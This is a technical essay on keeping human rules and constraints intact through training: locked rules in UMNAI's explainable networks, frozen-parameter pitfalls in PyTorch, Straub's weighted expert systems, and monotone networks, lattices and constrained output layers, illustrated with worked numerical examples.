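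Checking a rule at more points leaves fewer gaps, but in an ordinary network some inputs always go unchecked. Some interpretable models allow a complete check. If a tree has hard splits and the rule's region consists of whole leaves, checking each leaf's answer once covers every input in the region. In an additive model with a binned dose curve, comparing each bin with the next is enough to check that risk never falls as dose rises. The results of these checks apply to unseen inputs too, but only until a gradient step changes a leaf or a bin.

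## Rules locked against training

Locking a leaf or a bin is the surest way to stop a gradient step from changing it. As with the locked glucose rule earlier, its parameters then stay fixed, but training can still change the model's answer through other parameters.

*Method for injecting human knowledge into AI models*, a patent from the Maltese company UMNAI, covers adding knowledge to readable networks and locking it. The inventors, Angelo Dalli and Mauro Pirrone, applied for the patent in February 2021, and the US patent office granted it in January 2022 as number 11,232,357.

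Patents don't have to include findings, and this one describes no experiment. Its few accuracy figures only illustrate how a person might spot a weak rule. But the network is simple enough that one can check the main claim about locking with arithmetic.

### A network of regions and formulas

*Architecture for an Explainable Neural Network* (Dalli and Pirrone, 2021), an earlier patent, describes the network itself. The network has two parts that work side by side. The conditional network decides which region an input falls in, and the prediction network computes a separate formula for each region. The model multiplies each formula's value by 1 if the input lies in that formula's region and by 0 if it doesn't, so only the formula that applies contributes to the output.

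UMNAI's example has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and four rules:

| Rule | Region | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x \le 10$ | $\sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 y + \beta_3 xy)$ |
| 1 | $10 < x \le 20$ | $\sigma(\beta_4 + \beta_5 xy)$ |
| 2 | $x > 20$ and $y \le 15$ | $\sigma(\beta_6 + \beta_7 x^2 + \beta_8 y^2)$ |
| 3 | $x > 20$ and $y > 15$ | $\sigma(\beta_9 + \beta_{10}\, y)$ |

Training sets the coefficients $\beta$. For an input with $x = 25$ and $y = 10$, the first layer of the conditional network checks simple conditions such as "$x > 20$" and "$y \le 15$". The next layer combines them into regions, and only the region of Rule 2 gets a 1. The prediction network computes all four formulas anyway, but the other three drop out. In general, the answer is

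$$f(x, y) = \sum_i P_i\, s_i\, Y_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is the answer of rule $i$, $s_i$ is 1 if the input lies in its region and 0 otherwise, and $P_i$ is a weight. As long as the regions don't overlap, every $P_i$ can stay fixed at 1.

A separate procedure, such as clustering, finds the initial regions. Gradient descent then adjusts the coefficients and, if the user allows it, the regions. It can move a boundary such as $x = 10$ only if the condition is replaced with a soft version.

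### Adding rules, steps and regions

A person who knows the right answer can write it as a new rule or change the condition of an existing one. In one of UMNAI's examples, a telecoms operator's model decides whether to approve a connection, and one of its rules applies only to devices that run Windows. If the operator isn't allowed to treat operating systems differently, someone can delete that condition, although other inputs correlated with the operating system could bring back some of the difference.

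People can make these changes in an expert system, which shows the network as a list of rules. The software then converts the list back into a network. Some rules that an expert system can run have no equivalent in the network. These can stay in the expert system, where gradient descent can't change them. This may be the simplest way to lock a rule that nobody wants refined by the data.

Knowledge can also go into steps before and after the model. For example, an earlier step might convert inches to metres so that two lengths are comparable, and a later one might check the explanation for signs of bias and hold the decision until a person approves it. Training doesn't change these steps unless someone converts the whole sequence into one trainable network, which UMNAI also proposes. The steps would then need their own locks.

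Sometimes a person knows where a model needs attention but not what the answer should be. A doctor who has noticed that patients of a certain age with a certain condition respond unusually could define those patients as a region and leave its formula blank for gradient descent to fit. UMNAI calls this human-assisted focusing, and suggests finding regions that need it by measuring each rule's accuracy separately. In its illustration, the model as a whole is 96% accurate and its four rules are 98%, 98%, 96% and 92% accurate, so a person would look at the fourth rule first.

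Only patients inside the doctor's region affect the gradient of its formula, because the switch is 0 for everyone else. This protects the formula from unrelated records but can leave it with very little data. If the formula has four coefficients, like Rule 0, and the records contain only six such patients, it will mostly fit the noise in those six. If the records contain none, the coefficients get no gradient and keep their starting values. If those values are zero, everyone in the region would get $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.

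UMNAI also allows a separate procedure to fit the formula. The procedure creates more cases by slightly altering existing ones, runs another model on them and fits a linear formula to that model's outputs. This can produce any number of cases, but the region's formula then approximates the other model, so it doesn't help the doctor if that model is also wrong about these patients.

The boundary of such a region can stay locked while its formula keeps learning. Later training may change the answer completely without violating the doctor's instructions, because the doctor never specified an answer. The region becomes redundant only if its formula ends up the same as the one around it.

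### When two rules cover the same case

Rule 0 covers every case with $x \le 10$. In UMNAI's example, a human then adds Rule 4, "if $x = 4$, the answer is 0.8". In the network, this rule becomes a unit that outputs 1 when $x$ is 4, together with a constant of 0.8 that has no links to the inputs. Both rules now apply at $x = 4$. Suppose Rule 0 gives 0.6 there.

One solution is to use only one of the two rules, always giving priority to either the human's rule or the most recent one. Either way, the model outputs 0.8, and Rule 4 works as an exception to Rule 0.

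The other solution is a weighted sum. If the human's rule has a weight of $w$ and Rule 0 has the rest, the answer is

$$0.8\,w + (1 - w)\,Y_0.$$

With equal weights, this is $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70$. Neither rule gives this answer, so strictly speaking, the human's instruction has failed before any further training.

Adding an overlapping rule also makes the old weights of 1 unsuitable, because the sum would be 1.4, which can't be a probability. If the network instead adds the rules' scores and then applies the sigmoid, the answer is 0.86, higher than either rule gives alone.

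An exception has to come before the rule it overrides. For rules that don't overlap, UMNAI suggests checking the ones that apply most often first. If someone kept that order after adding Rule 4 as an exception to Rule 0, Rule 0 would come first because it covers far more cases, and Rule 4 would never have any effect.

### Overriding a rule without changing it

UMNAI claims that a locked directive "cannot be overridden or modified by the AI system", whether the system is training or running. Locking does prevent modification, but whether anything can override the rule depends on how the model resolves conflicts.

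Suppose continued training lowers Rule 0's answer at $x = 4$ from 0.6 to 0.2. This can happen without any new example at $x = 4$, because Rule 0 uses the same coefficients for all cases with $x \le 10$. The table shows the model's answer at $x = 4$ when Rule 4 and all the weights are locked.

| Conflict resolution | Rule 0 gives 0.6 | Rule 0 gives 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human's rule first | 0.80 | 0.80 |
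| Weighted sum, 80% on the human's rule | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The claim is true under strict priority, but with equal weights the answer falls to 0.50 even though the human's rule is unchanged. A model that outputs "yes" only above 0.5 would then no longer follow the rule.

A locked weight still limits how far changes to Rule 0 can move the model's answer. Rule 0 can only give answers between 0 and 1, so the model's answer must stay between $0.8w$ and $1 - 0.2w$. With equal weights, the range is 0.4 to 0.9. The human's rule needs a weight above 0.625 to keep the answer above 0.5 however Rule 0 changes.

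This guarantee no longer holds if the weights are trainable, which UMNAI suggests for overlapping regions so that the network can learn how much each rule should count. Suppose a record with $x = 4$ has the answer 0. With equal weights and Rule 0 at 0.6, the error is 0.7, and the output rises with $w$ at a rate of $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to $w$ is $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$, and one step at a learning rate of 0.5 lowers $w$ from 0.5 to 0.43. More records like this could reduce $w$ to zero. The human's rule would then still be locked and readable in the network, but it would contribute nothing to the output. KENN's learned rule weights have the same weakness.

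Training can also cancel the human's rule by adjusting Rule 0. Suppose the records at $x = 4$ average 0.6, which is what Rule 0 predicted before the human's rule was added. The weighted sum of 0.70 is now too high, so gradient descent lowers Rule 0. Once Rule 0 gives 0.4 at $x = 4$, the model predicts $(0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6$ again. Lowering Rule 0's coefficients also changes the predictions in cases such as $x = 3$ and $x = 5$, where only Rule 0 applies. This would increase the error there, so training would probably settle on a compromise that is somewhat wrong for all the records.

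Strict priority avoids this side effect because Rule 0's switch is off at $x = 4$, so records there don't affect its coefficients. This is useful if the human added the rule because those records were wrong, but if the human was wrong, data can't correct the model's answer at $x = 4$.

Two of the patent's formal claims cover locking, one for a safety rule that the model can't change and the other for regions that gradient descent can't change. Neither claim mentions the final answer. UMNAI's description also includes options that would undo the protection. In one, the human's input is only a starting point for training, as in KBANN. In another, a monitoring system disables a human's rule if the rule changes the model's performance or causes other unexpected behaviour. This system might disable the rules that correct bad records, since those rules lower measured accuracy.

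Engineers also have to decide whether an action should depend on a rule's own value or on the final answer. UMNAI describes a system that gives a warning when Rule 4's value exceeds 0.7 and takes protective action when it reaches 0.8. If Rule 4 is at 0.8 and Rule 0 is at 0.6, with equal weights, the final answer is 0.70. Rule 4's value would trigger both actions, but the final answer would trigger neither.

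### Changes outside training

Even with strict priority, a change in how the program prepares its inputs can make the rule apply to the wrong cases. Programs often standardize an input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If $x$ has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, then $x = 4$ becomes $-1.2$, and the locked condition in the network is "the standardized input equals $-1.2$". If the team later retrains on data with an average of 11 and the same standard deviation, and recomputes the standardization, $-1.2$ corresponds to $x = 5$. The rule then applies to cases with $x = 5$, although no locked number has changed, and cases with $x = 4$ go back to Rule 0. To prevent this, the team can lock the standardization too, or apply the rule to the original value of $x$.

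An exact match such as $x = 4$ works for whole numbers, but it would miss a sensor reading of 4.01. A narrow range would be safer for measurements.

A lock also applies to only one model, so if the team trains a replacement from scratch, someone must add Rule 4 again. Converting the network directly into rules and back preserves Rule 4, but UMNAI also describes a procedure that fits new rules to samples of another model's answers. If the program draws those samples from a continuous range, practically none will have $x$ exactly equal to 4, so the new rules will almost certainly omit the exception.

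Other people can also override the rule, as UMNAI intends. Suppose a colleague adds "if $x < 5$, the answer is 0.3". If the most recent rule takes priority, the answer at $x = 4$ is now 0.3. Ranking human rules above machine rules doesn't prevent this, because both rules come from humans. UMNAI proposes votes among users and a tamper-proof record of changes. The record would let the first expert see who overrode her rule, but it wouldn't prevent the override.

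For safety rules, UMNAI goes further and recommends building a small network into hardware that every decision must pass through. For example, a secure chip could hold a warehouse robot's limits near people. The chip protects these limits from software changes, and it works like strict priority if nothing after it can alter the decision. But it still depends on its inputs, so if retraining makes the robot's vision system worse at detecting people, the chip may not receive the signal that should trigger the limits.

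### Locking parameters in software

The lock is usually a setting in the training program. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, each block of parameters has a setting called `requires_grad`. When it is off, PyTorch doesn't compute a gradient for that block. PyTorch's documentation recommends this method for freezing part of a model. Gradients can still pass through the locked part to trainable parameters earlier in the model.

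The optimizer, which changes the parameters, checks whether each one has a stored gradient and ignores this setting. According to PyTorch's *SGD*, the documentation page for ordinary gradient descent, optimizers skip a parameter with no stored gradient but still carry out a step if the gradient is zero.

That step can change the parameter if the program uses weight decay. For a parameter $\theta$ with gradient $g$, the update is

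$$g \leftarrow g + \lambda\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $g$ starts at zero, the result is

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, each step multiplies the parameter by 0.999. A human's answer of 0.8 would fall to 0.72 after 100 steps and to 0.29 after 1,000. If the 4 in the condition "$x = 4$" is also a parameter, a single step changes it to 3.996, and the rule no longer applies to any whole number.

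Weight decay is off by default in this optimizer but on in PyTorch's *AdamW*, a popular alternative, with a strength of 0.01. AdamW subtracts the decay directly from the parameter instead of adding it to the gradient. At the default learning rate of 0.001, decay alone would reduce a parameter from 0.8 to 0.29 in 100,000 steps.

Momentum causes a similar problem when someone locks a parameter partway through training. The optimizer keeps a running total of past gradients and continues to apply that total as it fades. If the total is 0.2, the momentum setting is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, the parameter moves another 0.18 after its gradient becomes zero, enough to change an answer from 0.8 to 0.62.

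A thread on PyTorch's user forum, *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, shows this with Adam, an optimizer that also keeps running averages. A forum member turned off `requires_grad` for a weight and set its gradients by hand. The weight still moved from −2.61 to −3.19 when its gradient was exactly zero, and it stopped only once the stored gradient was removed. Few people set gradients by hand, so the example is artificial. Current versions of PyTorch delete stored gradients between steps by default, so the usual way of freezing whole layers works.

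Training is more likely to change a locked rule than a locked layer, because the setting that freezes parameters applies to an entire block. A human's rule may be just one row in a block that also contains machine-made rules. To lock only that row, a programmer might set its gradient to zero at every step and leave the rest trainable. Weight decay and momentum can still change the row when its gradient is zero.

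It is safer to store the human's rule in its own block and leave that block out of the optimizer's parameter list. A reply in *Some questions about Autograd mechanics docs*, another thread on the forum, gives the same advice. If the rule has to share a block, the program can copy the original values back after every step. In either case, comparing the locked values before and after training takes one line of code and catches such mistakes. The usual PyTorch file stores parameter values but not their `requires_grad` settings, so it is also worth checking the lock whenever a saved model is reloaded.

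### Fixed connections with trainable weights

In UMNAI's example, the human fixes an answer and training adjusts the rules around it. *Gradient descent training expert system* (Straub, 2021) takes nearly the opposite approach, in which people decide which facts can influence which conclusions and training adjusts only how much each fact counts.

The system consists of facts, each with a value from 0 to 1, and rules that compute one fact from exactly two others:

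$$c = w_1 a + w_2 b, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1,$$

where both weights lie between 0 and 1. A conclusion can serve as an input to further rules, so people can build long chains. A designer might write a rule that the suspicion of phishing depends on how odd a link looks and how unfamiliar the sender is. If these facts have values of 0.9 and 0.4 and the weights are equal, the suspicion is 0.65.

To train the system, a user supplies input facts and the correct value of a target fact. The amount by which a rule's weights change is

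$$D_i = \frac{C_i}{C_{\text{total}}}\; V\; \frac{|R_P - R_T|}{\max(R_P,\, R_T)},$$

where $R_P$ is the correct value, $R_T$ is the system's value and $V$ is the speed of training. $C_i$ is the rule's contribution to the target, and $C_{\text{total}}$ is the sum over all rules that contribute. If other rules lie between a rule and the target, the program multiplies its contribution by their weights, so distant rules usually change less.

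Suppose the correct suspicion in the example is 0.8 and $V$ is 0.1. With only one rule, each weight changes by $0.1 \times 0.15/0.8$, or about 0.019. The answer was too low, so weight moves from the smaller fact to the larger one. The weights become 0.519 for the larger fact and 0.481 for the smaller, and the suspicion rises to 0.659.

Because the connections are fixed, training can't make a conclusion depend on a fact that isn't connected to it, although a connected fact can act as a proxy for one the designer deliberately left out. Training also can't reverse the direction of a rule, because no weight can be negative. But it can reduce a weight to zero. If the correct suspicion is 0.95 in every example like the one above, no weights can produce it, since a weighted average never exceeds its larger input. Training would move all the weight to the link, and the sender would no longer have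 any effect, though the rule would look the same on the designer's diagram. A minimum weight for each fact would prevent this.

Straub describes the method as gradient descent, but his formula changes the weights by a different amount than a true gradient would, because it leaves out the difference between the two facts. If the facts are 0.61 and 0.60, shifting weight between them barely affects the conclusion, so a true gradient would be close to zero. With a correct value of 0.8, his formula would still shift about 0.024 of the weight in one step and improve the answer by only 0.0002. About twenty such steps would take the weights from 0.5 each to 1 and 0, so examples that contain almost no information about a rule could completely change its weights.

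Conflicts between rules are also handled differently. If two rules compute the same fact, the value from the later rule replaces the earlier one. This resembles UMNAI's priority, except that the outcome depends on the order in which the program runs the rules.

Straub's paper introduces the software and gives no accuracy results. He refers to a separate 2021 article for the experiments on the method. He lists four projects that were using the software but reports only their aims. They concerned sentencing in US federal courts, patent applications, deceptive online content and phishing links. He acknowledges that someone has to build each network by hand, and that this only works for problems people already understand well.

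In the sentencing project, the network's locked connections follow the official sentencing guidelines, and training on past cases sets the weights. The guidelines therefore determine which factors count, but how much each one counts depends on what judges have done. The NDSU Research Foundation, which offers Straub's method for licensing, advertises decisions based on "human-approved rules and facts" in *Gradient Descent Training for Defensible Artificial Intelligence*. That description is true of the connections, but the method doesn't require anyone to approve the weights.

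This concern is older than Straub's system. *The Automatic Training of Rule Bases that Use Numerical Uncertainty Representations* (2013), a 1980s conference paper put online in 2013, also used numerical optimization to train the weights of an expert system's rules. Tests on a simple classification system were promising, but training took a lot of computation, and it was unclear whether the method would work for larger systems. The paper also raised the questions of how to interpret weights that no expert chose and who is accountable for them. A designer can explain why a defendant's criminal record should affect the sentence, but if training gives it a weight of 0.83, she can justify that number only by pointing to the past cases.

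## Constraints built into the form of the model

No weight in Straub's rules can be negative, so training can't make a conclusion fall when one of its facts rises. Similarly, if the form of a whole model can only produce functions with a required property, that property holds for every setting of the trainable parameters. Gradient descent can't break it on any data, and neither can weight decay or momentum. Retraining from scratch also preserves it, as long as the form stays the same.

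The most common constraint of this kind is monotonicity, which means the output never falls as a chosen input rises while all other inputs stay the same. For example, a model might require that risk never falls as dose rises. If the output must never rise, one can reverse the sign of the input.

### Weights that stay positive

The weight of the model $f(x) = wx$ can be written as $w = e^v$, where $v$ is the number that training adjusts. Then $w$ is positive for every value of $v$, so $f$ rises with $x$.

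Suppose $v$ starts at 0, so $w = 1$, and the only training example has input $x = 1$ and target $-1$. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, an ordinary weight would reach 0 after one step and settle at $-1$. With $w = e^v$, the first step takes $v$ to $-1$ and $w$ to 0.37, and the second takes $w$ to 0.29. After 100 steps, $w$ is about 0.02, and it keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

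This way of writing a parameter is called a reparameterization. Other versions use the square or the absolute value of a free number. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses the absolute value. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the square instead because it is differentiable everywhere, which helps training converge. The choice also changes the effect of weight decay, which pulls the free number toward 0. This moves a squared weight toward 0 but an exponential one toward $e^0 = 1$.

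In a network, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies an activation function such as the sigmoid. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), which models how materials respond to loads, gives a short proof that positive weights and non-decreasing activations make the whole network monotone. Let $h$ be the values that enter a layer, and suppose none of them falls when the input rises from $x$ to $x'$. Then

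$$h(x) \le h(x') \;\Rightarrow\; Wh(x) + b \le Wh(x') + b \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma\big(Wh(x)+b\big) \le \sigma\big(Wh(x')+b\big).$$

The first step holds because no weight in $W$ is negative, and the second because $\sigma$ never decreases. The assumption is true for the first layer, whose input is $x$ itself, so by induction it is true for every layer. The constants $b$ can take any value.

Often only some inputs need the constraint. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarizes a method for constraining only those inputs. The method restricts their first-layer weights, leaves the first-layer weights of the other inputs free, and keeps every weight in the later layers non-negative.

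### What convex activations rule out

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never decreases. Combining non-decreasing convex functions with positive weights gives another convex function, so a monotone ReLU network can only produce curves that get steeper or stay straight.

The strength curve of concrete is concave. Suppose the strength is 0 at the start, 30 after 7 days and 40 after 14. A convex curve that is right at both ends can't exceed 20 at 7 days, because it can't rise above the straight line between them, and more data or longer training would not change that.

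Sigmoids avoid this limit. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves that four layers of hard-threshold units, which steep sigmoids resemble, are enough to approximate any monotone function. However, the network may need many more units than one with unrestricted weights. Sigmoids are also nearly flat at both ends, so their gradients can vanish, and their outputs are bounded, so the network can't continue a rising trend beyond the training data.

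Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that ReLU also works if its layers alternate with a mirrored version, $\min(0, z)$, which is flat on the other side. Four layers are again enough. They then propose a layer that needs no restriction on its weights:

$$\hat f(x) = W^{+}\sigma(x) + W^{-}\sigma(-x) + b,$$

where $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. With ReLU, a weight of 2 gives $2\max(0,x)$. A weight of $-2$ gives $-2\max(0,-x)$, which equals $2\min(0,x)$ and also rises with $x$. Gradient descent can change the sign of a weight, but that only changes which side of the curve is flat.

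On a heart disease dataset where two of 13 features had a monotone effect, this network was 94% accurate, compared with 89% for a plain network with non-negative weights and sigmoids. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, the two were nearly equal, at 69.5% and 69.3%. Every method in the comparison was monotone, so the results don't show how much the constraint itself lowers accuracy.

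### Monotone curves in additive models

An additive model can be both monotone and readable, whereas a monotone network is not necessarily readable. *Statistical Inference for Additive Monotone Models under the Fixed Lattice Design* (2026) studies additive models in which each curve must be monotone. If the model has no pair terms, this makes its output monotone too.

For a binned dose curve, a reparameterization builds each value from the one before:

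$$\theta_1, \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 + e^{v_1}, \qquad \theta_3 = \theta_2 + e^{v_2}.$$

The bins can never be out of order, but they now share parameters. A record in the third bin changes $\theta_1$ and $v_1$ as well as $v_2$, so it also changes the answers in the first two bins. If an expert sets the value of one bin by hand, records in other bins can now change it, which separate bins prevented.

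Some models called "monotone" don't have the constraint built into their form. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), which treats monotonicity as a fairness requirement in credit scoring, adds a term to the loss instead. In its review of the field, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes another approach, training an ordinary network and then proving that it is monotone. The proof covers only the parameters that were checked, so further training requires a new one.

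### Lattice models

An additive model without pair terms can't represent an effect of dose that depends on age. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) presents a readable alternative developed at Google. The model is a lattice, a table that stores the model's outputs at regularly spaced inputs, and it interpolates between those points.

With dose $x_1$ and age $x_2$ both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest lattice has four values:

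$$f(x) = \theta_{00}(1-x_1)(1-x_2) + \theta_{10}\,x_1(1-x_2) + \theta_{01}(1-x_1)\,x_2 + \theta_{11}\,x_1x_2.$$

Here $\theta_{10}$ is the risk for the youngest patients at the highest dose, and so on. The slope with respect to dose is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = (1-x_2)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00}) + x_2(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01}).$$

Since $x_2$ lies between 0 and 1, this is never negative if

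$$\theta_{10} \ge \theta_{00} \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_{11} \ge \theta_{01}.$$

Both inequalities are also necessary, because only the first difference matters at the youngest age and only the second matters at the oldest. So comparing neighbouring values is enough to check the constraint for every possible patient. For example, the model satisfies the constraint if the risks at the low dose are 0.1 for the young and 0.2 for the old, and those at the high dose are 0.3 and 0.6.

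The table grows quickly with the number of features. With two points per feature, 16 features need 65,536 values, and making 15 of them monotone takes 491,520 inequalities. To keep tables small, Gupta and colleagues first pass each feature through its own monotone curve, which they fit along with the table. In a five-feature task, matching advertisements to searches, this reduced the model from 1,024 parameters to 57, with no significant difference in accuracy (78.7% for the smaller model, 78.4% for the larger). *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You et al., 2017) stacks several layers of lattices and keeps the guarantee, but a person can no longer read the values inside the stack directly as answers.

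### Projection has to be repeated

The numbers in a lattice are free parameters, so a gradient step can put them in the wrong order. Suppose new records show low risk for young patients at the high dose, and one step lowers $\theta_{10}$ from 0.3 to 0.04, below $\theta_{00}$, which is still 0.1. The training program then applies a projection, which replaces the parameters with the closest set that satisfies the inequalities. Here both values become 0.07.

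The projection restores the constraint, but it also lowers the predicted risk for young patients at the low dose from 0.1 to 0.07, although the new records contained no such patients. If an expert had set the 0.1 by hand, the projection would overwrite it.

Projecting exactly onto hundreds of thousands of inequalities after every step takes too long, so Gupta and colleagues follow each gradient step until it reaches a limit, then continue only in directions that don't cross it. TensorFlow Lattice, Google's software for these models, uses Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto one group of inequalities at a time (*Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2020). *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses the same algorithm.

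Unlike a reparameterization, a projection protects the constraint only while someone keeps applying it, which the next team to train the model may not realize. *Layer weight constraints*, a documentation page for the neural network library Keras, states that projections run after each gradient update "when using fit()", the library's standard training command. A team that writes its own training loop has to add them. In PyTorch Lattice, the projection is a separate function, `apply_constraints()`. Running `assert_constraints()`, which lists any violations, is a quick way to check whether the constraint still holds after continued training.

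Yanagisawa, Miyaguchi and Katsuki (2022), in *Hierarchical Lattice Layer for Partially Monotone Neural Networks*, remove the need for projection. For three neighbouring values between 0 and 1, they write

$$f_0 = g_0, \qquad f_1 = (1-g_1)f_0 + g_1, \qquad f_2 = (1-g_2)f_1 + g_2,$$

where each $g$ comes out of a sigmoid and so lies between 0 and 1. Each value covers some fraction of the distance from the previous value up to 1. If the fractions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Raising $g_0$ to 0.4 changes them to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.85, still in order. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train the model, and Yanagisawa and colleagues report that it predicts as well as the projected lattice on real datasets.

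This version also needs table points only for the monotone features, so it can handle many other inputs. But a neural network computes the fractions from those other inputs, so a person can no longer read the whole table. A projected lattice is easier to read and edit, while this version is safer to give to a team that doesn't know about the constraint.

### Output layers that enforce requirements

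Some requirements concern the answers for a single case, such as "the lowest temperature must not exceed the highest". Constraint-guided steps still left a few violations in the weather problem, but the model's form can rule them out completely. The network produces two free numbers $a$ and $b$, and the final layer outputs $a$ as the low and $a + e^b$ as the high.

A network can keep a family's predicted expenses within its income if it has an extra output for the money left over. Suppose the income is 1,000 and the network gives scores of 1 for rent, 0 for food and 0 for money left over. The final layer takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total, giving shares of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The predicted expenses are then 576 for rent and 212 for food. Their sum stays below 1,000 whatever the scores are, because the share left over is always positive. *LinSATNet* (2024)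 extends this approach to several linear limits with non-negative coefficients. Its layer adds an extra variable for the unused part of each limit and rescales the outputs repeatedly until they satisfy all the limits.

To make outputs satisfy linear equations, *Expressing linear equality constraints in feedforward neural networks* (2022) adds a correction to the scores before the activation. Suppose two sigmoid outputs must sum to 1, but their scores are 2 and 1, which give outputs of 0.88 and 0.73. Subtracting 1.5 from both scores gives 0.62 and 0.38. The correction varies from case to case, so the model has to solve for it each time.

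A logical requirement can allow alternatives, such as a drug dose of either zero or 5 to 10 milligrams. *MultiplexNet* (2021) gives each alternative its own final calculation and trains the network to select one, as the survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes. In the dosing example, one branch would output 0 and the other $5 + 5\sigma(z)$, so the network could never output 3 milligrams. *MultiplexNet* reports good accuracy from less training data and full compliance with the requirements, which methods that add a penalty to the loss didn't achieve.

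For classifiers, *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a layer that rearranges the class scores only if the answer breaks a safety rule. Suppose "discharge" scores 3 and "admit" scores 2, but a rule forbids discharge for this patient. Swapping the two scores makes "admit" the answer. If no order of the classes satisfies the rules, the model gives no answer.

A fixed layer of this kind has no parameters for gradient descent to change, so it acts like a human rule with strict priority. It is just as vulnerable as such a rule to changes in how the program prepares the inputs. The layer can also make a readable model's explanation misleading. If the rules favour discharge and the layer changes the answer to admission, a person who reads only the rules will wrongly expect discharge, so the layer should appear in the list as the last rule.

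These layers look at one prediction at a time, so they can't enforce monotonicity, which compares the predictions for two different inputs.

### Accuracy with and without the constraint

Gupta and colleagues removed the monotonicity constraints from a lattice that judges whether two descriptions refer to the same business. They trained it on 8,000 examples, and seven of the nine features were supposed to have a monotone effect. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.4%, a small but statistically significant loss. The constraints probably helped by stopping the model from fitting noise.

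The opposite happened with 400 million pairs of YouTube videos. The model without constraints was about half a percentage point better at predicting which of two videos a user had clicked. But in a live test, where the system ranked all videos for real users, the constrained models did better on measures of user engagement. Gupta and colleagues think the click records were a biased sample, since users can click only on videos that the old system already ranked highly. The unconstrained model fitted those videos more closely by behaving less sensibly on others. This is good evidence that accuracy on held-out records can understate the value of a constraint, although Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the live test.

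The largest recent comparison uses boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees instead of adjusting a fixed set of parameters by gradient descent. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained them on five credit datasets with constraints such as "more late payments never reduce the risk of default", without constraints, and with every constraint reversed. The table shows the relative loss in the area under the ROC curve for XGBoost, one of the three libraries he tested.

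| Dataset | Training records | Constrained features | Loss, correct direction | Loss, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

The losses for German Credit could be due to chance, because its test set has only 300 records. On the two largest datasets, the correct constraints barely reduced performance. They also removed real violations. Without the constraints, the predicted risk in the Taiwan model fell in places as payments became later.

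The exception is the Polish bankruptcy data, where the constraints also made the predicted probabilities about 13% worse on the Brier score, a measure of squared error. Koklev attributes this to having too many constraints (41) for so few records. Another possibility is that some of the constraints are false. Reversing all of them raised the loss only from 2.3% to about 4%, which would be surprising if they were all correct and important.

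These trees need the constraint at every stage of training, as a projected lattice does. The libraries enforce it while building each tree, so if someone later adds trees with the constraint turned off, the sum of all the trees may no longer be monotone.

Constraints can control how a curve bends as well as whether it rises or falls. *ParamBoost* (2026) fits smooth curves to data on how people choose between means of transport. Its constraints required that a higher cost or a longer journey never make an option more attractive, and that each further increase matter less. With these constraints, predictions were slightly worse but the curves were easier to understand.

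### Wrong constraints, exceptions and correlated inputs

The second assumption was wrong for travel time by bus and rail, so the modellers gave those two features the opposite curvature. Gradient descent could not have made that correction, because no parameter values could produce that curvature in the original form.

If the true effect runs entirely against a constraint, training can at most flatten the curve, as with the weight that shrank toward zero. The feature then drops out of the model, and other features may take over part of its effect. In an additive or lattice model, a person can see this as a long row of equal values in a curve that should rise. Such a row is a sign that the data contradict the constraint, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

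Exceptions are also hard to add. Suppose risk never falls as dose rises, except above 50 milligrams, where patients also receive an antidote. In a network with positive weights, the constraint covers all patients, so someone has to add a separate branch for those on the higher doses. A lattice needs less work if it has a grid point at 50 milligrams, because one can drop the inequalities above that point and keep the rest.

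Adding the exception as a rule with priority can break the constraint by accident. Suppose a monotone model gives 0.5 at $x = 4$ and 0.6 at $x = 5$, and a human then adds a rule that sets the output at $x = 4$ to 0.8. The output now falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as $x$ rises. The model still contains both the constraint and the exception, but its output follows only the exception.

A monotonicity constraint applies only when the other inputs stay the same, and in real data they rarely do. For example, a model whose risk score is half the dose in milligrams minus two points per monitoring visit satisfies the constraint that the score must not fall as the dose rises. But if doctors schedule three more visits for patients who get 10 milligrams more, the score changes by $5 - 6 = -1$, so patients on higher doses get lower scores. Continued training can strengthen this pattern by changing the weight for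 visits, which the constraint doesn't restrict.

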